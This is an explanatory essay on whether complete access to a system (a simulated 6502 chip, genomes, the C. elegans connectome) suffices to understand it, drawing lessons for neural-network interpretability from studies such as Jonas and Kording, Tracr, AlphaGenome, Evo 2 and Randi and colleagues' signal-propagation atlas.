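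The 6502 does use a two-phase clock, so this was a real discovery about the chip. But an investigator who learned only that a chip has a clock and uses memory would still know little about how it computes. Also, Jonas and Kording could name the patterns only because they had a list to check them against.

Many neuroscientists believed their main problem was a lack of data. Jonas and Kording had all the data on the chip and still fell well short of understanding it, so they concluded that more data would not be enough. They think neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking", not that neuroscientists could never understand it.

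People designed the 6502 in an orderly hierarchy, and nobody tried to hide how it works, but standard methods still failed to explain it. The failure of the same methods on brains is therefore poor evidence that evolution made brains disorderly, which weakens the argument from evolution. The result doesn't support the view that brains are orderly either, since the methods also found neat tuning curves and rhythms in the chip that meant nothing.

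### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording raise some of the objections themselves. A brain works with continuous signals, runs far more slowly and does far more at once, and a typical nerve cell has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas brains evolved, so they advise caution about generalising from processors to brains. But they don't dismiss the failure on those grounds, because a brain also has modules that can change how they handle inputs, rhythms that may act as clocks, and a few connections that matter much more than the rest. In several respects the chip should have been easier to understand, since it has one kind of part, far fewer modules and no randomness.

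The difference in origin may still matter for particular methods. The failure of any one of about 44% of the chip's transistors stopped every game, whereas animals lose nerve cells all the time and carry on. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes how Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of cells in larval zebrafish. The effects on behaviour varied a lot, and in one case the fish swam more often after losing cells in an area that scientists had thought important for swimming. Benster argues that such lesions tend to alter behaviour subtly, while a damaged computer either crashes or runs, so neuroscientists may learn more from mapping a brain than from mapping a chip.

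Critics can also object that Jonas and Kording applied the methods naively, a word the two use themselves. They took the standard tools that graduate students learn, ran them once, and did not follow up the results as a good laboratory would. Benster sketches a better strategy, in which an investigator could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then study handfuls of transistors and recognise the logic gates, and then test small circuits such as an adder. With the wiring diagram, the investigator could fit these pieces together into the hierarchy that engineers know.

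This plan can greatly reduce the number of checks. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and a carry has 17 inputs, and so 131,072 possible input combinations. Someone who has noticed that it is a chain of eight one-bit adders needs to check only the eight input combinations of a one-bit adder and the links between the adders. The saving depends on the circuit having such parts, and Benster concedes that nobody knows whether a brain does.

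The three games were also a narrow set of behaviours. The simulator was too slow to play a game for long and had no working joystick, so the chip did little more than start up. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum, but reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely difficult to find a task that uses only one of a brain's abilities. That is a fair answer for neuroscience, but it doesn't apply to trained networks, because researchers can give them any inputs they like.

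The Visual6502 team did reverse engineer this chip, using photographs of the silicon to build a simulation that runs the original software. Physicists and engineers already knew exactly what a transistor does, so the team could work out the rest from how the transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording call the wiring the crucial first step and say that their study would have been impossible without it. They also write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that a processor has adders. A complete record of a system can therefore be useful, but the experiment shows that an investigator learns little from it without some idea of what the system might be made of.

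### What carries over to neural networks

A researcher who has a network's weights starts in roughly the same position as Jonas and Kording. They had most of the advantages Olah lists, such as complete recordings, exact ablation and perfect repeats. Their simulated chip, unlike Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, also had no physical side effects that its diagram left out. Their failure is therefore a direct warning that these advantages are not enough.

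Two differences favour network researchers. Jonas and Kording ran only games, while a researcher studying a language model can compare thousands of sentences that differ in a single word. Transistors are also either on or off, so a small change to the input usually changes nothing, and researchers have no useful gradient to follow, as they would in a network.

However, the chip's investigators knew what to look for, because engineers have names for the chip's modules and Jonas and Kording had 25 reference signals. Nobody has such a list for a large language model. If a researcher ablates a neuron and only the arithmetic scores fall, the neuron may take part in arithmetic, or it may handle digits, which the other tests did not contain. Concluding from the scores alone that it takes part in arithmetic would repeat the Donkey Kong mistake. Access to the weights does not prevent this mistake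 but makes it easy to discover, because the researcher can write a test that has digits and no sums.

In 2017, Jonas and Kording made their own comparison between brains and artificial networks. They thought people had made some progress in understanding networks that classify images, but that more complex networks were "completely opaque". They took this as a bad sign for neuroscience if the brain learns by anything like gradient descent. This reverses the argument from evolution, because it predicts difficulty in understanding brains from difficulty in understanding networks.

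### Tests on systems with known answers

Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists should routinely test their methods on processors. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that the methods should be tested but prefers to use trained networks. These resemble brains more closely than a chip does, because they consist of many simple units that sum weighted inputs in parallel and because they learn their abilities. Full access also prevents researchers from attributing an unexplained result to a region they did not record, as neuroscientists often do.

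Grace Lindsay sees it as an advantage that nobody knows how these networks work, because an investigator who knows the answer may reach it partly through that knowledge and credit the method. She would judge a method by whether its results lead to further experiments that come out as predicted. She grades the outcomes from worst to best: results that nobody can interpret, results that give some intuition but suggest no experiment, results that suggest an experiment, and results that the experiment confirms.

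Her example is a network that reads handwritten digits through different kinds of visual noise. Suppose an analysis separates one layer's activity into patterns that vary with the digit and patterns that vary with the noise. If the analysis is right, the network should read the digits better when researchers delete the noise patterns from that layer and run it again. She also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, because a method looks better than it is when its failures go unpublished.

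Lindsay cites earlier work of this kind on the tuning of single neurons. In several studies of artificial networks, strongly tuned neurons mattered far less to performance than neuroscientists' attention to them would suggest, and in some cases strong tuning was associated with worse performance. Not every method can be tested this way, however. Ordinary networks have no rhythms or random noise, so they cannot be used to check the analysis of regional rhythms that Jonas and Kording tried on the chip. A confirmed prediction is also weaker evidence than a known answer, because a wrong account can lead to the same prediction as the right one.

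Neuroscientists often compare an artificial network with recordings from a monkey's visual areas and treat a good match as evidence that the brain works in a similar way. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) scored many image networks against such recordings and found that networks of very different designs scored almost equally in most areas. The designs could be equally good models of the brain, or the scoring method could be unable to distinguish them. To find out which, they replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew and included the same design among the candidates.

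They used two scores. For the regression score, a program predicts each neuron in the target from a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer of the candidate, and then checks the predictions on images it has not used for fitting. The other score, centered kernel alignment, compares whole layers. Let X be a table of one layer's responses, with a row for each image, a column for each neuron and each column shifted to average zero, and let Y be the same for the other layer. Then

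CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for identical layers. It also stays the same if somebody rotates the coordinates of either layer, so it avoids the problem of hidden coordinates.

The regression score was highest for the right design in most layers, but in several it was highest for a wrong one. For example, some layers of ResNet18, which passes signals only forwards, matched CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops, better than they matched the right design. A neuroscientist relying on this score would have inferred feedback connections that did not exist. Centered kernel alignment always scored the right design highest, though sometimes by a small margin.

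Han and colleagues then asked which of two families the target belonged to, a broader question that neuroscientists care about more. Convolutional networks apply the same small detectors across an image, while transformers, the family behind most language models, use an operation called attention to combine information from distant parts of the input. The candidates were 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, none an exact copy of the target, and the two families' scores overlapped in almost all layers.

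These were ideal conditions, with no noise and 3,000 recorded neurons per layer, and real experiments would do worse. Recording every neuron made identification by centered kernel alignment more reliable, and so did using natural-looking images instead of textures and noise. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had 3,000 or more, which may explain some of the difference between image types. But the scores may already be near their ceiling, since the network AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Han and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists establish the brain's architecture separately, through anatomical and other experiments.

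Researchers who study artificial networks already know the architecture, so they don't face that question. But they face the same difficulty when they compare a network's internal activity with a proposed explanation of it, because a close match cannot rule out a different mechanism that produces similar activity.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short, human-written program into the weights of a working transformer, so the network's mechanism is known down to each weight. One program reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For the text "xacx" it should give 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each character with a 1 if it is an "x" and a 0 otherwise, and a later attention layer averages the marks up to each position. The network holds 14 numbers at each position, of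 which twelve represent the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running fraction. The compiler can also produce networks that sort numbers or check whether brackets balance.

An interpretability researcher can apply a method to a compiled network and check the result against the program it was compiled from. But the compiler gives each variable its own place, which training usually doesn't do. Lindner and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to compress the compiled networks into fewer dimensions while keeping the computation the same. The compressed networks dropped variables they didn't need and overlapped the less important ones, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

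A method that fails on a compiled network has little chance on a trained one, so these tests are good for ruling methods out. Success is weaker evidence, because the programs are tiny and a person wrote them. Nobody could compile a program that writes conversational English as well as a trained model does, because nobody has written one. Lindsay's approach can be used on models that do this, but its results are less certain.

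### The same gaps in two fields

One reason a method can detect something real and still miss the explanation is that it answers a different kind of question. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three kinds, which He, Achterberg and colleagues, including Lindsay, illustrate with a cash register in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). One can ask what the machine does (it adds), what procedure it uses (it adds the last digits and carries), and what parts it is made of (cogs in one machine, silicon in another). They think most interpretability research has been about the parts, some has begun to address procedures, and few people have asked carefully what the network as a whole is computing.

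*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the mistakes that researchers in the two fields make when inferring mechanisms from observations. Some of these mistakes match errors that the chip experiment exposed.

One mistake is to assume that the unit a method examines is the unit that matters. Scientists could still decode which task a monkey was doing from its prefrontal cortex after they excluded every neuron that was individually selective for the task. In artificial networks, too, a neuron's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance. Hu and colleagues do not rule out studying single neurons, since ablating some interpretable neurons has had the expected effect, but they want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it. Jonas and Kording's algorithm illustrates the risk, since it sorted transistors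 into types, while the chip's designers had thought in terms of registers and adders.

A system also may not use all the information it contains. Scientists can detect an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, and some of the chip's transistors followed screen brightness without helping to set it. Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether a system uses information by removing or changing it and checking whether later steps change as expected.

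Even a successful intervention may mislead, because the size of its effect depends on how the rest of the system responds. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, yet birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The sudden silence evidently upsets other circuits that depend on the region, so the immediate effect exaggerates its role. In language models, the effect can instead understate a part's role. When researchers ablate attention heads, the components that move information between positions, backup mechanisms may partly make up for the loss, by different amounts on different inputs. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a part performs, and to predict from that where an effect should appear and what should stay unchanged.

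Knowing what several parts do doesn't tell us how they depend on one another. The only example Hu and colleagues give of this is from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its premotor cortex hold the plan. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the wait was over. So either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, and experiments on one side alone would not have shown this. The equivalent experiment on a neural network is much easier with access to its weights.

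Hu and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a framework, so their paper can't show how often researchers in either field make these mistakes. They also warn that measurements can mislead. In one common experiment, a researcher runs a network on an altered input and replaces some of its activity with activity from the run on the original input, to see which part restores the original answer. Even with exact weights, the result can depend on how the researcher altered the input and scored the answer.

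Researchers have found that the procedure a language model uses may stay the same through training, and across models of different sizes, while the components that carry it out change. Hu and colleagues suggest repeating an analysis under new conditions to learn which level of description still holds. For a network, that may mean retraining it from a different random start, whereas a neuroscientist needs another animal.

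## What complete genomes have and have not explained

Jonas and Kording tried their methods on a machine that engineers had designed. Genomes allow a similar test on something that evolved, because biologists can read a whole genome, copy it as a file and, increasingly, change single letters of it in living cells. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four chemicals, and would take up less than a gigabyte of storage. The genome is the part of an organism most similar to a network's weights.

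### The smallest genome

If knowing a complete genome were enough to understand an organism, the organism with the smallest genome should be the easiest to understand. In 2016 Craig Venter and colleagues published a genome they had made as small as they could. They started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats and cattle, and left out nearly all the genes it could lose without dying or growing much more slowly. They then synthesised the remaining DNA and transplanted it into a living cell of a related species. The resulting organism, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, of which 438 encode proteins and 35 encode functional RNA molecules.

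The cell needs nearly every gene it has, so biologists can't dismiss the ones they don't understand as leftovers. Venter's team could not say exactly what 149 of the genes, or 31.5%, were for. According to *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome*, the team could give 84 of these only a general label, such as "binds DNA", and could infer nothing about the other 65. Deleting genes, like lesioning the microprocessor, had shown which parts mattered but not why, because hundreds of the deletions had much the same effect and the cell either died or barely grew.

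The number of unexplained genes has fallen since then. A later analysis, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, counts roughly 66, about 15% of the protein-coding genes, and suggests functions for about a quarter of those. Other counts differ. The review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* mentions 30 essential genes of unknown function in syn3A, a sturdier version of the cell, but also reports that researchers later annotated all 452 of its protein-coding genes. An annotation can mean very little, though. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* describes computer analyses that suggested roles for 66 of the original 149. Of these, 24 were possible transporters, proteins that move something across the cell's membrane, and researchers still have to find out what they move.

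Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, attributed the difficulty partly to evolutionary tinkering. A new function has to use some structure the cell already has, which leads to kludges. They advised biologists to think like engineers, asking what a cell has to do and then looking for a gene that might do it.

Work on chemical damage shows how this can be useful. Some molecules in a cell spoil by themselves or through the mistakes of enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions, so a cell needs ways to repair or remove them. *Metabolite Damage and Damage Control in a Minimal Genome* reports a search for such systems in syn3A and experiments that confirmed several of them. A previously unexplained part of an enzyme that helps make NAD, a molecule cells use in handling energy, turned out to proofread the enzyme's work. The researchers also know they have yet to identify the system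 that deals with methylglyoxal, a toxic by-product.

Larger genomes have more genes of unknown function. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes that lack experimental evidence of function* reports the 35% figure for perhaps the best-studied organism. Biologists worked out *E. coli*'s network motifs while the functions of many of its genes were still unknown.

### Simulating a whole cell

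The minimal cell, syn3A, is small enough for researchers to simulate nearly all of its known chemistry. Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues built a model that follows its reactions as it grows and copies its DNA, and the model's results generally matched experiments. A newer version also tracks where things are in the cell. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* uses a timetable taken from the average of 50 runs, in which the cell starts copying its DNA after 5 minutes, finishes after 50, has doubled its volume after 65 and completes its cycle after 105.

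This is a good deal more than anyone can do for a human cell, but much of what goes into such simulations comes from the laboratory. For example, the chromosome study sets the copying speed at 100 letters a second, a value based on measurements in a related bacterium. Two copying machines work their way round the chromosome from the same starting point, so its 543,000 letters take

543,000 / (2 × 100) ≈ 2,700 seconds,

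or 45 minutes, which matches the timetable. Nobody calculated the speed from the genome. A protein of unknown function also cannot do its job in the simulation, because nobody knows what job to give it.

Models that represent the cell's physical structure leave out even more. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* criticises two of them for including DNA and ribosomes but not the thousands of other proteins in the cell's fluid, or the electrical forces between molecules. The modellers placed the ribosomes where experiments had found them, then fitted the DNA into the remaining space. This method almost guaranteed that the DNA would spread through the whole cell, as it does in reality. The model in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* does include 7,193 proteins, but its cell has about half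 the real diameter, and so about an eighth of the volume, to keep the calculation manageable.

### Twelve thousand variants for one trait

Biologists can identify a gene that a cell needs to survive by deleting it and seeing the cell die. But most inherited differences between people come from places in the genome where some people carry one letter and others carry another. Each of these variants has such a small effect that biologists can detect it only with statistics. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, tested about 1.4 million common variants in 5.4 million people and found 12,111 that were independently linked to height. Together these account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry.

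On average, then, each variant accounts for 40% / 12,111, or about 0.003%, of the variation. To turn this into a length, let p be the proportion of copies of the genome that carry a variant and β the change in height for each copy a person has, measured in standard deviations. Then

share of variation = 2p(1 − p)β².

If half of all copies carry a variant, a share of 0.000033 gives a β of about 0.008. Adult height has a standard deviation of about 6.5 centimetres within each sex, so one copy of the variant adds or removes about half a millimetre.

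Height is therefore an extreme example of a polygenic trait. According to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, a 2010 study of over 180,000 people found 180 places in the genome that explained about 10% of the variation, although twin studies suggest that around 80% is inherited. Much larger samples closed a good part of that gap. But a score built from the 12,111 variants still predicts a stranger's height only about as well as the average of the parents' heights, which accounts for roughly 44% of the variation. Combining the two raises the figure to about 55%.

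The score does much worse on people of mainly African ancestry, explaining about 10% of the variation in their height. Most of the listed variants are probably markers, which people tend to inherit together with whatever affects height. Treating a marker as the cause would be the same kind of mistake as that of the bank that confused postcodes with low incomes. Yengo and colleagues estimate that up to 84% of the loss in accuracy can be explained by two differences between populations: how often the markers and causes go together, and how common the variants are.

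The map is much more useful for predicting height than for explaining it. Yengo and colleagues call identifying the responsible genes and how they act "a key bottleneck". Up to 31% of the variants lie more than 50,000 letters from any gene. Still, samples of about 250,000 people were enough to identify the broad groups of genes involved, and adding five million more people did not change those groups. The variants also cluster near genes whose mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. Biologists can therefore say roughly what kinds of process affect height, but not what most of the 12,111 variants do.

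### When almost every gene matters

In *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017), Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so many variants affect one trait. In this model, a modest number of core genes act on the trait directly, and far more peripheral genes are active in the same cells. Genes regulate one another through such dense networks that a change in almost any active gene slightly affects the core genes. If each gene affected ten others, with no overlap, a change in one gene would reach 10,000 genes in four steps, about half of the human genes that encode proteins. Each peripheral gene has a tiny effect, but together they account for most of the inherited variation in the trait.

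If they are right, most of the variants that statistics can find reveal little about how the trait itself works. Naomi Wray and colleagues replied in 2018 that common diseases are more complicated than a division into core and peripheral genes implies. The height map also limits the idea, because 7,209 regions covering about 21% of the genome contain nearly all the variation in height that common variants explain in people of European ancestry. But that still leaves thousands of regions to investigate, and the model concerns active genes rather than every stretch of DNA.

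The omnigenic model resembles what interpretability researchers call a distributed representation, in which a network stores one concept across many neurons. The reverse pattern, in which one part serves many functions, appears in both pleiotropic genes and polysemantic neurons.

Pleiotropic genes are less like polysemantic neurons than they first appear, because a gene with many effects may have only one job. Faults in a single gene cause the disease phenylketonuria, which can bring severe intellectual disability, pale skin and hair, and a musty smell. These symptoms look as unrelated as the things that excite a polysemantic neuron, but they all follow from the loss of one enzyme. The enzyme converts phenylalanine, one of the building blocks of protein, into another building block. Without it, phenylalanine accumulates and disturbs the body's chemistry. Doctors who understand this can prevent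 most of the harm with a special diet.

A polysemantic neuron, by contrast, responds to unrelated inputs directly. If superposition is the cause, researchers should be able to separate the concepts by finding better coordinates. Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that moving from parts with many meanings to units with one might also help with genomes. It could help where a biologist has grouped the effects badly, but the phenylketonuria gene's many effects all follow from one reaction, so there is nothing to separate and the biologist has to trace the reaction's consequences.

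The genetics of height also describes differences between people. A gene that everyone carries in the same form explains none of the variation, however much it contributes to growth. Geneticists study these differences partly because they cannot alter people's genomes to see what happens, whereas a researcher can change a weight in a network to study what it does.

### Letters without the rules for running them

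A language model's computation is billions of simple arithmetic steps. The program that runs the model contains the rules for all of them, and the weights and the program together determine the result.

Biologists know only some of the rules that turn a genome into an organism. Cells read the protein-coding parts three letters at a time, and a one-page table matches each triplet to an amino acid. But how often a cell reads a gene depends on which proteins attach to the DNA near it. Whether a protein attaches depends on its shape and electrical charge, how many copies are present, and what has already attached. Nobody can calculate all this exactly from the DNA sequence. A nerve cell and a liver cell have practically the same genome but behave very differently, because development left them with different proteins and different chemical marks on their DNA.

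A genome's effects also depend on its surroundings. Two children with the same phenylketonuria mutation develop very differently if only one keeps to the diet. The makers of the minimal cell needed a living cell to start up their genome, whereas a file of weights will run on any computer with enough memory. Much of the damage that syn3A has to repair comes from side reactions that no gene specifies, so someone reading the genome could find the repair gene and have no idea what it was for.

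This weakens the inference from genomes to networks. When a biologist cannot predict what a variant will do, the cause may be unknown chemistry, a disorderly genome or both, and we can't tell from the slow progress of genetics how much each contributes. Network researchers have no unknown chemistry to deal with, but they still have to discover how the weights are organised, which was laborious even for Beer's small agent.

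### Predicting what a variant does

A machine-learning program can get around the missing rules by learning from laboratory measurements how DNA sequences relate to what cells do with them, without anybody working out the chemistry. Such programs are much needed because more than 98% of the variants that biologists have observed in people lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome, where the table of triplets does not apply.

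AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement for human cells, such as how much RNA a particular tissue makes from each position. To assess a variant, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the variant and compare the predictions. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best rival model on 25 of 26 tests of variant effects.

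The best available model, AlphaGenome, can still be far from accurate. For variants known to change the activity of a gene, the rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking) between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.49, up from 0.39 for the best earlier model. In a comparison of 17,675 effects the correlation was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues compared only the sizes of the effects, ignoring direction. AlphaGenome therefore often gets the direction right but is poor at ranking variants by the size of their effects. It did much better on the variants for which it predicted the largest effects, with a correlation of 0.73.

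The model also has trouble with regulatory DNA more than 100,000 letters from its gene and with differences between cell types. Avsec and colleagues had not yet tested it on the complete genomes of individual people, which such models are known to handle poorly. It cannot predict traits like height, because they also depend on development and environment.

AlphaGenome had mixed results in an outside test. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* compared its predictions with experiments on 166 variants, 29 of which changed the activity of a short piece of DNA. The model predicted a significant change of some kind for 62% of those 29 and for 47% of the others. Its predicted changes in RNA were tiny and almost unrelated to the measured effects. The experiments tested each piece of DNA outside its normal place in the genome, which may explain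 part of the mismatch.

Researchers can also use AlphaGenome to look for explanations through in silico mutagenesis, in which a program replaces each letter in a stretch of DNA, one at a time, with each of the other three and records how the prediction changes. A stretch of 1,000 letters needs 3,000 predictions, each taking under a second. Avsec and colleagues applied the procedure to a mutation, found in some leukaemias, that inserts two letters about 7,500 letters from a gene called *TAL1* and makes cells read the gene too much. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters of the site affected the prediction for *TAL1*. After the insertion, the prediction depended on a short pattern to which a protein called MYB attaches, and experimenters had already found that the mutation works through MYB. The prediction also depended on a second pattern nearby, whose role nobody knows.

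The procedure ablates the input. It can suggest which DNA letters matter, and biologists can test those suggestions in the laboratory, but it does not explain how AlphaGenome works internally.

### Looking inside a model of genomes

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, which *Nature* published in March 2026, used less information to train their model. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, with no measurements and no labels for genes. The larger version has 40 billion weights. To judge a mutation, the researchers compare the probability P that the model gives to each version of the sequence:

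score = log P(mutated) − log P(original).

A strongly negative score means the mutated sequence is unlike the DNA that has survived in living things, and such mutations are often harmful. The scores separate harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, although nobody trained the model on examples of either. Evo 2 also learned that certain single-celled organisms use a different signal to end a protein, but it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding sequence to recognise these organisms.

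Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an update from the model's main developer, reports that after further training on the genomes of similar viruses, the model designed genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the 285 that researchers tested could reproduce. Random sequences would practically never work, but a success rate of about one in 18 for a virus with only 11 genes suggests there is still much to understand. Of 24 pieces of DNA designed to be more accessible in one type of human cell than in another, 4 were more than twice as accessible in the intended type. Arc Institute eventually wants to design whole collections of genes without giving the model explicit rules. Success would show that the model predicts well, but the rules might still be unknown.

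Anyone can download Evo 2's weights, so researchers have full access to a model that has learned a good deal of biology. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on one of its layers. These are separate networks that learn to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* compares the features with known biological concepts. Some match the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Others match places where regulatory proteins attach, or elements of protein structure.

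Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features by how well they match known concepts. The method's main limit is that researchers can readily name only the features that correspond to something already known, as with the patterns in Jonas and Kording's chip. A feature that matches no known concept might reflect undiscovered biology or be an accident of training, and researchers would need further experiments to find out which.

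A feature's label can be accurate for some genomes and wrong for others. One of Evo 2's features seemed to mark prophages, stretches of DNA that viruses have left in the genomes of bacteria. *LAMBDA*, a set of tests for genomic models, used this feature to find prophages in other genomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored an average of 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier based on Evo 2. The feature was active only at the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to DNA unrelated to viruses.

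## What complete wiring diagrams of brains have and have not explained

Genes only indirectly determine which nerve cells connect, so biologists who want to explain behaviour have also tried starting from the finished wiring. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first connectome, that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices through an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre from one photograph to the next. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them, according to Discover Magazine's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System*, and biologists can recognise the same neurons in every individual.

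### A worm that nobody can simulate

Scientists hoped the diagram would let them predict the worm's behaviour in any circumstances, and they have explained some of it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists experiments in which researchers used light to switch neurons on or off and found which ones set the rhythm of the worm's movement or guide it along a chemical trail. Each experiment dealt with a small part of the nervous system.

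Nobody has built a simulation of the whole *C. elegans* worm that reproduces its behaviour in general. The OpenWorm project had fairly solid evidence for its model of the worm's muscles and the physics of its swimming, but only very partial information about its neurons. In 2023, Haspel, Baker and colleagues wrote in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that nobody could yet simulate any entire nervous system. More recent models cover parts of the problem. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core set of neurons that drive the worm forwards or backwards. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), the existing recordings are still too small for a model of the whole worm. They also come from different animals, which makes it hard to combine data on wiring,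 molecules and activity.

The wiring diagram omits much of what a simulation needs. As Olah remarked, it does not show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. It also does not show how fast a signal acts or how a neuron behaves without input. Haspel and colleagues quote a 2013 warning by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder that, without such facts, nobody could work out the activity "of even two neurons" from the wiring diagram.

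### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured some of these missing facts. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to a certain kind of light and glow when calcium rises inside them. They held each worm still, aimed a laser at one neuron for a third or half of a second, and watched the rest of the head for 30 seconds before moving to another neuron. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, a signal reliably travelled from the first neuron to the second in 1,310 of these pairs.

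To find out what the wiring predicts, they built a computer model of the network. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, the contact points where one neuron signals to another, and estimated whether it excites or inhibits from the genes that the neurons use. They stimulated each neuron in the model and let the signals spread along every path. To compare the predicted with the measured responses, they used the score

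R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)².

A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair, regardless of the wiring, scores 0. The wiring model scored below 0. Pairs with a large predicted response still tended to have a larger measured one, and neurons with a direct connection were more likely to pass on a signal. But many directly connected pairs showed no sign of a signal, and some pairs had a large response when the model predicted almost none.

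One cause is that synapse counts and genes are poor guides to a connection's effect. The neuron AFD, for instance, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical but excites it with another. Randi and colleagues therefore let a program choose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggested that some signals were travelling outside the connections in the wiring diagram.

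Neurons can also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. All three responded strongly, but their responses were weak or absent in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that passed signals in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, and think there are probably many more. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) has since mapped this chemical network separately.

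Chemistry explains only part of the mismatch, because signals in the mutants matched the wiring better than those in ordinary worms but still badly. Responses also varied between worms and between trials, probably because of the animal's state, its recent history and differences in wiring. Mistaken assumptions in the model may account for some of the mismatch. The engineered worms also crawled at less than a fifth of the usual speed. These doubts affect the size of the mismatch more than its existence, because the comparison between ordinary worms and mutants doesn't depend on the model.

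Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons would be active together without stimulation. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the wiring model did somewhat better, and a simulation based on the measured signals did best.

### What a complete account of the worm would take

Haspel and colleagues propose extending such measurements until they can simulate the whole animal. They would treat each neuron as a function that turns the recent activity of its inputs and the worm's current state into an output. After estimating this function for every neuron and muscle cell, researchers could connect the functions in a computer and attach them to a simulated body. Engineers simulate microprocessors in the same way, from a list of transistors and a description of what each does. Konrad Kording, a coauthor of the proposal, had earlier found with Eric Jonas that neuroscientists' usual methods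 could not explain a microprocessor even with its complete wiring diagram.

Estimating the functions would require stimulating neurons as well as recording them. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third neuron may drive both. Stimulating one and recording the other helps distinguish these cases. Haspel and colleagues therefore want to stimulate every neuron, alone and in combination, while recording all the rest. Combinations matter because a neuron may respond to two inputs together but to neither alone. Randi's experiment could not detect such responses.

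The number of combinations grows quickly with group size. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs. With one stimulation every 30 seconds, as in Randi's experiment, trying each pair once would take about 380 hours, or nearly 570 sessions of 40 minutes. Trying every group of three would take more than four years without a break. Stimulating ten random neurons in each trial would cover 45 pairs at a time, so about 1,000 trials would cover each pair once on average. But responses vary, so researchers have to repeat every measurement, and they have to repeat it again when the worm is hungry, asleep or alarmed if they want a model that works in those conditions.

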